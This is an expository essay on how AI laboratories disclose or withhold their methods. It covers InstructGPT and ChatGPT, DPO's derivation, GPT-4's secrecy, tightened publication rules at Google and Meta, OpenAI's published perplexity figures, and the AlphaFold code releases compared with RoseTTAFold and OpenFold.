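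The last row of the table matters because OpenAI's commercial models differed from those in the paper. In a footnote to its January announcement, OpenAI said it had trained them with a "slightly different" method, which it would describe later. The models were already on sale and became the API's default that month. According to Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), a later model, text-davinci-002, differed in that it learned by imitating people's answers and highly rated answers from other models. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used reinforcement learning and came out in the same week as ChatGPT. If Scale AI was right, competitors who tried text-davinci-002 during 2022 had not seen what the full published method could do in a product.

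### How ChatGPT relates to InstructGPT

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it called the model a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected data. Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI added the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. For the reward model, it took messages from conversations between contractors and the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each, and had the contractors rank them. It then ran PPO and repeated the process several times.

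ChatGPT combined a published method with private data and an unpublished model, and the model was the main thing competitors could not read about. It came from the GPT-3.5 series and finished training in early 2022. OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5, according to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022), and the ChatGPT announcement did not give the model's size or training data.

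ChatGPT also had a simple web page where anyone could use it for free, and more than a million people did within a week. OpenAI's staff told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that the reaction surprised them, because ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than models the company had offered through its API for most of a year.

### Why competitors had not released an equivalent

Some competitors already had similar systems. In April 2022 Anthropic published a paper on training an assistant with RLHF, along with much of its comparison data. It later said it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, another chatbot trained with RLHF, but did not release it either. Google had announced its chatbot LaMDA in 2021 and trained it on people's ratings, though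 without reinforcement learning. It let the public try only a few limited demonstrations.

A lack of know-how can't explain these cases. DeepMind had helped to invent the method. Anthropic's founders included two authors of the 2017 paper, and Amanda Askell, who had worked on InstructGPT, had moved there by the time the preprint appeared. Because these companies had people who had worked on the method, their chatbots are also poor evidence that a paper alone is enough to reproduce it.

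Caution explains Anthropic's delay better than Google's. Anthropic's 2022 paper confirms that it had a working assistant well before ChatGPT. Google's caution is hard to separate from its commercial interest. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google's leaders had told staff that the company had similar technology, but that wrong answers from a chatbot would damage its reputation more than a start-up's. Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, which a chatbot might undermine. Both companies opened chatbots to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and could hardly have started from nothing in that time. This makes it more believable that they chose to wait, although a company that a rival has just beaten has an obvious reason to say so.

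Other companies released chatbots before OpenAI did. In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in the United States. It was based on OPT-175B, Meta's weaker copy of GPT-3, and Meta had not trained it with RLHF. In September, Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public. Its founders were two former LaMDA developers, including Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper. Both had reportedly left Google because it would not release their work, which supports the view that the main obstacle at Google was a product decision.

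For organisations without such staff, know-how and a good starting model probably mattered more. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested a public model that outsiders had trained with PPO on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic. They could not find any settings at which it gave better answers than an ordinary language model with 2.8 billion weights, so the published algorithm and the data had not been enough to produce a useful result. This is only one model, though, and in the same study PPO improved a model that summarised Reddit posts. The published method seems to have been usable but difficult, which gave experienced teams an advantage until someone found an easier way.

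### Direct Preference Optimization

PPO is difficult partly because it needs many parts to work together. The program has to run the model being trained, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model, and usually another network that predicts future rewards, while generating new answers throughout training. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which lets developers aim for the same goal with a single loss function and a fixed set of comparisons.

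They started from the quantity that InstructGPT's training maximises, the reward minus the penalty. For any given reward, mathematicians already knew the ideal model:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This takes each answer's original probability and raises it if the reward is high. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But the formula can be turned round to give the reward:

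r(x, y) = β log[p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss,

−log σ(β log[p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)]).

This is the reward-model loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the rewards. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made it. Lowering this loss fits the rewards and trains the language model at the same time, so a developer doesn't need to train a separate reward model first.

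At the start of training p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 20 times more likely and the rejected one 20 times less likely, the difference is 0.1 × (3.0 + 3.0), or 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44. The program makes larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this adjustment, the model could produce nonsense.

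They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the dialogue test, DPO did at least as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which is far too slow for a product. The team barely tuned DPO's settings, so the results suggested that it needed less of the skill that had made PPO hard to copy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also named simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages.

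DPO is not always better than PPO. It learns from comparisons collected in advance, so it can't discover a good answer that isn't in the data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Shusheng Xu and colleagues reported that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on every test they tried, including programming problems. A team with enough expertise could therefore still get better results from PPO, even though it is harder to use.

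### From the Stanford paper to Meta's models

Meta had already built its own RLHF system for its Llama 2 chatbots, released in July 2023, using PPO and more than a million human comparisons. In April 2024, eleven months after the DPO preprint, it released the first Llama 3 models, which it said it had trained with both PPO and DPO. By July, when it published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta had chosen DPO for the whole family, including a model with 405 billion weights. Its researchers reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO on large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

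Meta thus used a method developed at a university on a model almost 70 times larger than any in the original paper. Its engineers left formatting tokens out of the loss, because these had caused some answers to repeat text or stop abruptly, and added a term that kept the preferred answers likely. DPO itself needs no reward model, but Meta still trained one to choose good answers for the imitation stage.

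Developers have since combined DPO with reinforcement learning. Meta said in April 2025 that it had trained its Llama 4 models with a short imitation stage, then reinforcement learning, then a short DPO stage. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO before reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, released in November 2025 with the model's weights, data and training code. The comparisons in Olmo 3's DPO stage came from models instead of human judges, so anyone with enough chips could repeat the whole procedure without hiring contractors.

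## 2023–2026: leading laboratories publish less

In 2022 OpenAI explained almost every step of the InstructGPT procedure. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model on 14 March 2023, was long but gave competitors much less to work from. It said that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, and then trained with RLHF. It gave no further details of the architecture, the model's size, the chips, the training compute, the dataset's construction or the training method. Readers of the GPT-3 paper could use the formula 6ND to estimate the price of rebuilding that model, but they could not do the same for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not disclose the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D).

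### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's method

OpenAI briefly gave two reasons, competition and the safety implications of large models. It did not explain how either applied to a particular detail, such as the number of weights. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he said in the same interview that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AI would one day be too powerful to give away.

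The two reasons can lead a company to withhold different things. A company worried about misuse would withhold whatever helps people cause harm and could publish the rest, while one worried about competitors would withhold anything useful to them, even if it was harmless. OpenAI's omissions seem to fit competition better, since knowing which chips it used would be of little help to someone planning harm. But if the safety concern is that rivals will speed up, it justifies the same omissions as competition does, and outsiders can't tell which motive is at work. Fox Business also raised a possible legal motive that OpenAI did not mention, which is that a company that lists its training data may give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit.

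OpenAI did describe one technical achievement at some length. It had forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, using the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

C is the training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 1.6 above c for a model trained with a millionth of GPT-4's compute and 0.8 above c for one trained with a ten-thousandth. A hundredfold increase in compute has halved the gap. Two more hundredfold increases reach GPT-4's compute and should halve the gap twice more, to 0.2. OpenAI fitted its curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the main run began, and reported that the forecast was very accurate.

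The researchers also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

A competitor could not use any of this directly. OpenAI did not publish the values of a, b and c, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It credited the accuracy of its forecasts to infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably at different sizes, but did not describe them. Other companies still learned from the report that a developer can forecast the result of a very large run before paying for it. This could help persuade managers to approve the money at a laboratory that already had engineers and chips. Cottier thought Google and DeepMind had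 lacked such approval before GPT-3.

### Google and Meta tighten their rules

OpenAI put its refusal in writing. Accounts of the rules at Google and Meta are less certain because they come mostly from unnamed staff who spoke to journalists.

Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019. In early 2023, it began letting researchers publish only after it had had a chance to use their findings in its products, according to Fox Business, which relayed a Washington Post report citing people familiar with an internal meeting. Google made the change partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. If the account is right, Google behaved as Arora and colleagues' study of American firms would predict, publishing less once a close competitor was using its work.

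Two years later the Financial Times described stricter rules at Google DeepMind, which by then combined Google's main AI laboratories. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers also described the laboratory holding back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed flaws in OpenAI's. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher from the Financial Times report who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

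DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process tells researchers early which work they can publish, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us. This is consistent with the researchers' account, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still delay the few that would help a competitor most. Daniel Zhang of Stanford had told Albergotti in early 2024 that large companies were still publishing many papers, but that the papers were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked.

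Six months is a significant delay by the standards of earlier cases. DeepMind itself took only seven months to surpass GPT-3 after OpenAI published its paper. But a delay protects a method only if competitors would otherwise have learned it from the paper rather than discovering it independently.

Meta changed course later. In February 2024, Albergotti called it the lone outlier in the industry because it was still publishing its research and releasing the weights of its Llama models. Two people told Huang and Weinberg, for *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, that in autumn 2025 Meta added a further review before its FAIR laboratory could publish. According to heise online's *FAIR*, Meta wanted the laboratory's scientists to work more on products and less on publications, since other companies could benefit from the papers. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had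 prevented researchers from publishing. The denial could be true even if the new review slowed them down.

Yann LeCun, who had joined Meta in 2013 and led AI research there, considered stepping down that September, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. In November he told colleagues he would leave to start a company, Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). How much the publication rules influenced his decision is unclear. He also disliked Meta's choice of another researcher as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group, and he was skeptical of the large language models the company was spending so much on.

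Anthropic has stated its policy more openly, telling Albergotti that it would publish all its safety research but withhold findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Bostrom had suggested a similar division in 2017, though he was concerned about a dangerous race rather than a company's market position.

### Counting papers

In 2026 John Ioannidis and colleagues tried to measure how much AI companies contribute to science. Their bioRxiv preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, covers 317 unicorns (private start-ups valued at $1 billion or more). They found that these companies contribute very little to the scientific literature. They also used citations as an imperfect measure of a paper's importance.

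According to a comment on the forum Hacker News, OpenAI has the most citations in the sample, followed by MEGVII, Hugging Face, Waymo, Momenta, Preferred Networks, Anthropic, Owkin, Databricks and Aibee. The three Chinese companies on this list, MEGVII, Momenta and Aibee, are known for computer vision or self-driving cars, not large language models, so their rankings are weak evidence of whether Chinese developers of language models disclose more than American ones.

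OpenAI's place at the top shows why such a ranking is a poor measure of current openness. The ranking uses cumulative citations, so old papers can keep a company near the top after it has stopped explaining its new models. Google and Meta, whose policy changes matter most here, are missing because they are not start-ups. A low count also doesn't prove that a company is hiding something. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a start-up may have more urgent things to do than write papers, and many of these firms probably sell products based on other companies' models and have no important method to disclose.

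The study also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now publish many of their technical descriptions. Even if it included them, it would count the GPT-4 report and the InstructGPT paper as one publication each, though only the InstructGPT paper explains how to train the model. In reply to the preprint, a commentator named Ghosh argued that released code, data and weights matter more than papers. This is often true for someone who wants to use a model, but weights alone are not enough for someone who wants to train one.

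### Scoring what companies disclose

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company out of 100 on what it tells the public about its main model, including the training data, the compute, the risks and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

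The fall in the average overstates the change. The researchers revised their questions for the first time in 2025, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored in the bottom half, with Midjourney and xAI getting 14 points each. The other nine companies averaged an estimated 46 to 52, so the newcomers account for a good part of the drop.

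The individual cases are more convincing because they don't depend on the scoring. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship, although it had described Llama 3 in detail. Google was so late with its report and safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments.

A company can score well without disclosing enough for outsiders to rebuild its model, because it also earns points for disclosing things such as energy use or its products' effects on society, which are useful to the public but not to competitors. IBM, which scored 95 points, was the only company to give enough detail for outside researchers to reproduce its training data. Companies that release their models' weights tend to score higher, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored poorly, so Stanford HAI warns against assuming that a company with open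 weights is open about everything else.

California and the European Union now have laws that require some disclosure about the risks of the most advanced models. These laws may do little to reverse the decline in publishing, because a company could tell a regulator a good deal about those risks without explaining its training method to competitors.

### The case for withholding

The simplest argument for publishing less is commercial. OpenAI used Google's transformer to build a product that threatened Google's search business. On Arrow's reasoning, a company that can keep more of the return through secrecy may pay for research it would otherwise not do. The public would then get more new methods but wait longer to read about them.

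People who worry about misuse make a different argument. According to Albergotti, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, warns that sophisticated attackers can download a model, disable its safety features and adapt it to their own purposes. This is a much stronger reason to withhold weights than to withhold a method, since an attacker who had only the method would still have to pay for the training. It does not explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture secret, because customers could use the model only through online services and could not download it.

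Bostrom's concern that openness leaves the leader less time for safety work applies more directly to methods. An OpenAI employee had cited a related worry about speeding up AI progress as one reason for holding back the GPT-3 paper. But secrecy slows only the leader's rivals, and they may spend more to catch up if they suspect a breakthrough. Withholding a method would slow the whole field only if other laboratories were far from finding it and the leader used its extra time cautiously. Outsiders can't check either condition while the method is secret.

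### The case against withholding

Secrecy makes a company's claims harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but some exam questions had appeared in its training data. The researchers scored the exams with and without those questions and reported the lower result. They also excluded BIG-bench, a well-known collection of tests, from their results after finding that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. These were sensible precautions, but outsiders could not repeat them without the data. OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That would allow some checking without informing competitors, though OpenAI would still choose the checkers.

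Another objection is that researchers who cannot publish will go elsewhere, since the promise of publication helped recruit them. Staff at DeepMind and Meta resented the new rules, yet many academics still choose industry. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 study based on nearly seven million papers. In its model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with average citations and ten years' experience. This comparison does not show why researchers move, or how many would have moved if companies had published more. It does suggest that pay, chips and interesting problems can make up for a good deal of the lost freedom to publish.

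The movement of researchers into companies also makes secrecy more harmful to science. When companies published, a university that lost a good researcher to one could still read the results, but now it may lose access to those too. Josh Albrecht of the start-up Imbue told Albergotti that the lack of openness had dampened academic research, and that the most successful AI companies had built on work from Google and universities. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried about a narrow group holding insights that are hard to publish, and called for large public computing resources. Without such resources, academics may be unable to test the ideas that matter for very large models, even when they think of them first.

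Albergotti gives RISC, a simplified kind of computer processor, as an older example of what publication can do. IBM came up with it in 1975 but had no commercial use for it. Researchers at Berkeley learned of the idea five years later and developed it with government money, and processors of this type now run almost every smartphone. A rule like Google's, which lets the company use a discovery before anyone else hears of it, could delay a paper on such an idea for a long time if the company saw no product in it. Until the paper came out, nobody outside the company would know there was anything to develop.

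### Researchers take knowledge with them

Researchers can still change jobs when a laboratory restricts publication. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google to co-found Character.AI and returned in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. In June 2026 The Information reported that he was joining OpenAI. Sherwood News described how Meta hired heavily from its competitors after the disappointing launch of Llama 4. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence group, had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI.

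None of this proves that anyone took a secret method to a new employer. Employees who leave are still bound by trade-secret law, and a company can sue if they take documents or code. It is much harder to stop them from using what they remember, and they may remember, for example, that a promising approach fails at large scale. Such knowledge could be valuable, since by Cottier's estimate most of the compute for GPT-3 went on tests and failed runs. A new employee who steers a team away from some of those experiments saves it money.

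Local law affects how quickly departing staff can take what they know to a competitor. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Companies in Britain have more scope to enforce them, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some staff there to such agreements for up to a year. In that time, much of what a person knows about current models can go out of date.

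Researchers also talk to one another without changing jobs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said they still collaborate across companies and borders (Hemmadi, 2025, *AI sovereignty and talent wars won’t slow Google down, chief scientist says*). How much they share about unpublished methods is unclear, but Collins's laser builders exchanged useful details by talking to one another.

Stricter rules on papers have not been enough to keep Google ahead. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind was struggling to keep its best researchers and had missed three deadlines for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Three of its engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding abilities. If they are right, the problem was Google's choice of direction, and keeping papers secret for longer would not have solved it. Google might have done even worse if it had published more.

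Staff moves between companies make it harder to judge whether public research limits secrecy, because companies that match a rival's unpublished method seldom say whether they hired someone who knew it.

### OpenAI publishes its pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the log-perplexity of several OpenAI models in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This is the next-token loss after pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI had long kept this kind of information to itself. Laboratories usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

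OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of training. The table converts some of the figures, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigns to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
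|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Pachocki associates these seemingly small changes with large gains in ability. He writes that the model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics, and he expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. No other developer had agreed to this when he proposed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

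The essay does not describe the architecture, the mixture of training data or the procedure that lowered the loss, so a competitor cannot use its figures to train a better model. Pachocki attributes the rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. He also says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models, but does not say what they were.

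The figures do help competitors see where OpenAI's progress came from. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, although almost three years separated them. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period therefore seem to have come from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has improved quickly again. This information could help a laboratory decide where to assign its researchers, even if it did not know OpenAI's methods. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures had a competitive disadvantage, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. In 2023 OpenAI had given safety as a reason to withhold GPT-4's details. The two positions are compatible, because a company can publish measures of its progress while keeping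 its methods secret.

Outsiders have doubts about the measure. Developers split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their scores are usually not comparable. Microsoft could place its model on the same scale only because the model uses OpenAI's tokeniser and Microsoft had access to the private test set. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki himself noted that the measure also does not capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

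In the same post, the blogger called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Anthropic might find this difficult for legal reasons, rather than because of competitors or safety. It had recently sold shares to the public, and the blogger thought securities law could make releasing the figures risky before the company's post-listing quiet period ended on 14 December.

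## 2020–2026: AlphaFold with and without its code

OpenAI and Google changed what they built as they became more secretive, so it is hard to say how much the secrecy itself held competitors back. Protein-structure prediction allows a closer comparison. Google's DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs have announced three related systems since 2020, mostly disclosing less each time. The table shows what outsiders received. Pseudocode outlines a program's steps in a form that people can follow but a computer cannot run.

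| | AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | IsoDDE, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Detailed, with pseudocode | Detailed, with pseudocode | No change | Too little for a rebuild |
| Code to run the model | Yes | No | For non-commercial use | No |
| Weights | Yes | No | For non-commercial organisations, on request | No |
| Training code | No | No | No | No |

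### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. The shape helps explain what the protein does and where a drug might attach to it. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 experimenters had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the amino-acid sequences of billions. A prediction program uses the sequence to predict where the protein's atoms go.

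Researchers compare such programs at CASP, a contest held every two years, using structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. One way to score a prediction is to lay it over the real structure and measure the distance dᵢ between the predicted and true positions of each residue's central carbon atom. The root-mean-square deviation is

r.m.s.d. = √[(1/n) Σ dᵢ²],

where n is the number of residues. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report that AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms at the 2020 contest, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. The next best entry had 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

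AlphaFold 2 first searches public databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein.

The main part of the network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of residues. It has 48 blocks of layers, and each block passes information between the tables. The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. So the network updates its entry for residues i and j by looking at every third residue k. Much simplified, one of these updates depends on

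Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ,

where a and b are numbers that the network computes from its entries for those pairs.

Finally, the structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the residues as separate rigid pieces, starts them all at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place over several rounds. The chain can break along the way, so the network can correct one part without moving the rest. The training loss measures each atom's error in every residue's frame of reference, so an atom must be in the right place relative to its neighbours.

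### RoseTTAFold: rebuilding from a conference talk

DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at the CASP conference in December 2020 but did not publish its paper until 15 July 2021. In the meantime, David Baker's group at the University of Washington tried to work out the rest. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what they had learned from the conference:

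- AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences themselves, where earlier programs had used statistics computed from them.
- It used attention to relate residues that are far apart in the chain.
- It passed information back and forth between a sequence track and a pair track.
- It refined the atoms' coordinates directly, using a transformer that handles rotated copies of a structure consistently.
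- The developers trained the whole system together, working back from errors in the final coordinates.

The group learned from this what the main parts were, but not how to connect them, so they tried many arrangements. They first built a two-track network that was considerably more accurate than their earlier program, which had come second to AlphaFold 2 at the contest. Then they added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates and let information flow between all three, whereas AlphaFold 2 works out coordinates only after it has finished with the sequences and pairs. The three-track version, RoseTTAFold, was the best they tested.

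On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold clearly beat every entry except AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggested several reasons for the remaining gap, including hardware. Their chips had too little memory to train RoseTTAFold on large proteins whole, so they trained it on pieces totalling 260 residues. DeepMind had also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction. For a protein of under 400 residues, RoseTTAFold needed a database search of about an hour and a half, then about 10 minutes on one gaming graphics card.

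The group entered RoseTTAFold in a continuous blind test on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the conference. Over the next five weeks it beat all the other servers in the test on 69 medium and hard proteins. It also helped crystallographers determine four structures they had been unable to solve. The group published the code and weights, and *Science* released the group's paper on the same day *Nature* released DeepMind's.

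RoseTTAFold shows that a short outline of a method can be enough for a very experienced group to build a similar system. Baker's laboratory had worked on protein structure for more than two decades, so its success is weak evidence of what a newcomer could have done. RoseTTAFold probably did not force DeepMind to publish, since DeepMind had submitted its paper to *Nature* in May, a month before the Baker group posted its preprint.

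### What the AlphaFold 2 release made possible

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's weights, the code to run it, and a long supplement explaining the method. A week later, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, used it to predict the structures of almost all human proteins. Its predictions have since grown to cover more than 200 million proteins from more than a million species, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of methods for drug discovery.

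Outsiders also changed the program. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* describes ColabFold, a version that needs less computing power and that people can run through a free Google service, and AFSample, which makes many more predictions to find a good one for a difficult protein. Others found almost immediately that, with small changes to the input, AlphaFold 2 could predict how two proteins fit together, although DeepMind had trained it on single chains.

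To study how AlphaFold 2 learned, researchers needed its training code and the data DeepMind had prepared for training, but DeepMind had released neither. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* is a study of proteins that switch between two shapes. Its researchers wanted to know whether AlphaFold 2 had been trained on both shapes. Without DeepMind's data, they instead checked the 132,000 protein chains used to train OpenFold, an open copy, and found both shapes of every protein there.

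The academics behind OpenFold had written their own training code from DeepMind's description. *OpenProteinSet* reports that they trained the model on 44 A100 chips and compared it with AlphaFold 2 on 90 parts of proteins from the 2022 CASP contest. On a scale of 0 to 100, OpenFold's mean score was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half of the targets.

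OpenFold would count as a replication even under Cottier's strict definition, but it did not start entirely from scratch. DeepMind had trained a first model, used it to predict about 350,000 structures, and then trained the final model on a mix of predicted and real structures. The OpenFold team could not afford to train the first model too, so it used DeepMind's published weights to make the predictions.

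OpenFold's developers also published their aligned sequences, which save the next team millions of hours of processor time, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*. Retraining also allows experiments that are impossible with the finished model. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes how Bryant and Noé trained a new model with AlphaFold 2's design without showing it proteins' alternative shapes. The model predicted 57% of those shapes correctly but performed poorly when the change in shape was large.

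### AlphaFold 3 and the protest over its code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including most drugs. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe simplifying the sequence processing and replacing the structure module with a diffusion model that starts from randomly placed atoms. Because the new module works directly with atoms instead of amino acids, it can handle almost any molecule.

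The main test with small molecules was PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein structures, each with a small molecule attached. A prediction succeeds if the molecule's r.m.s.d. is below 2 ångströms after aligning the part of the protein around it. AlphaFold 3 succeeded about 76% of the time, greatly outperforming traditional programs even though they received information from the solved structure.

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode and training settings but no code or weights. Scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that the website allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules. Nobody outside the company could therefore test one of the paper's central claims. They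 expected turning the pseudocode into a working program to take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked to see the code without success. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

The letter accused *Nature* of applying its rules on code unequally. The journal's editor, Magdalena Skipper, replied in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that its policy was to make code available on reasonable request, with exceptions. She said editors consider factors such as biosecurity, and in those cases look for an alternative to code, such as pseudocode. But an opinion piece in Undark pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason. DeepMind's stated reason was to balance access for researchers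 with commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs.

The Undark piece suggested that DeepMind should have posted only a preprint or blog post until it was ready to release everything. That would have kept *Nature*'s rules intact. Some Retraction Watch readers preferred that companies publish with restrictions rather than not at all. Both positions depend on what a company would do if a journal turned it away. If DeepMind had written only a blog post, outsiders might never have seen the pseudocode.

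DeepMind relented within days of the letter and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It released the model on 11 November, and *Nature* noted this in an *Addendum* by Abramson and colleagues. The code's licence forbids commercial use. Anyone who wants the weights must apply through the *AlphaFold 3* request form, and Google grants access at its sole discretion. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that companies cannot use the weights or the model's predictions, even for research. The terms also forbid training a similar model on the predictions. Users may not share the weights, which only people who received them directly from Google may use.

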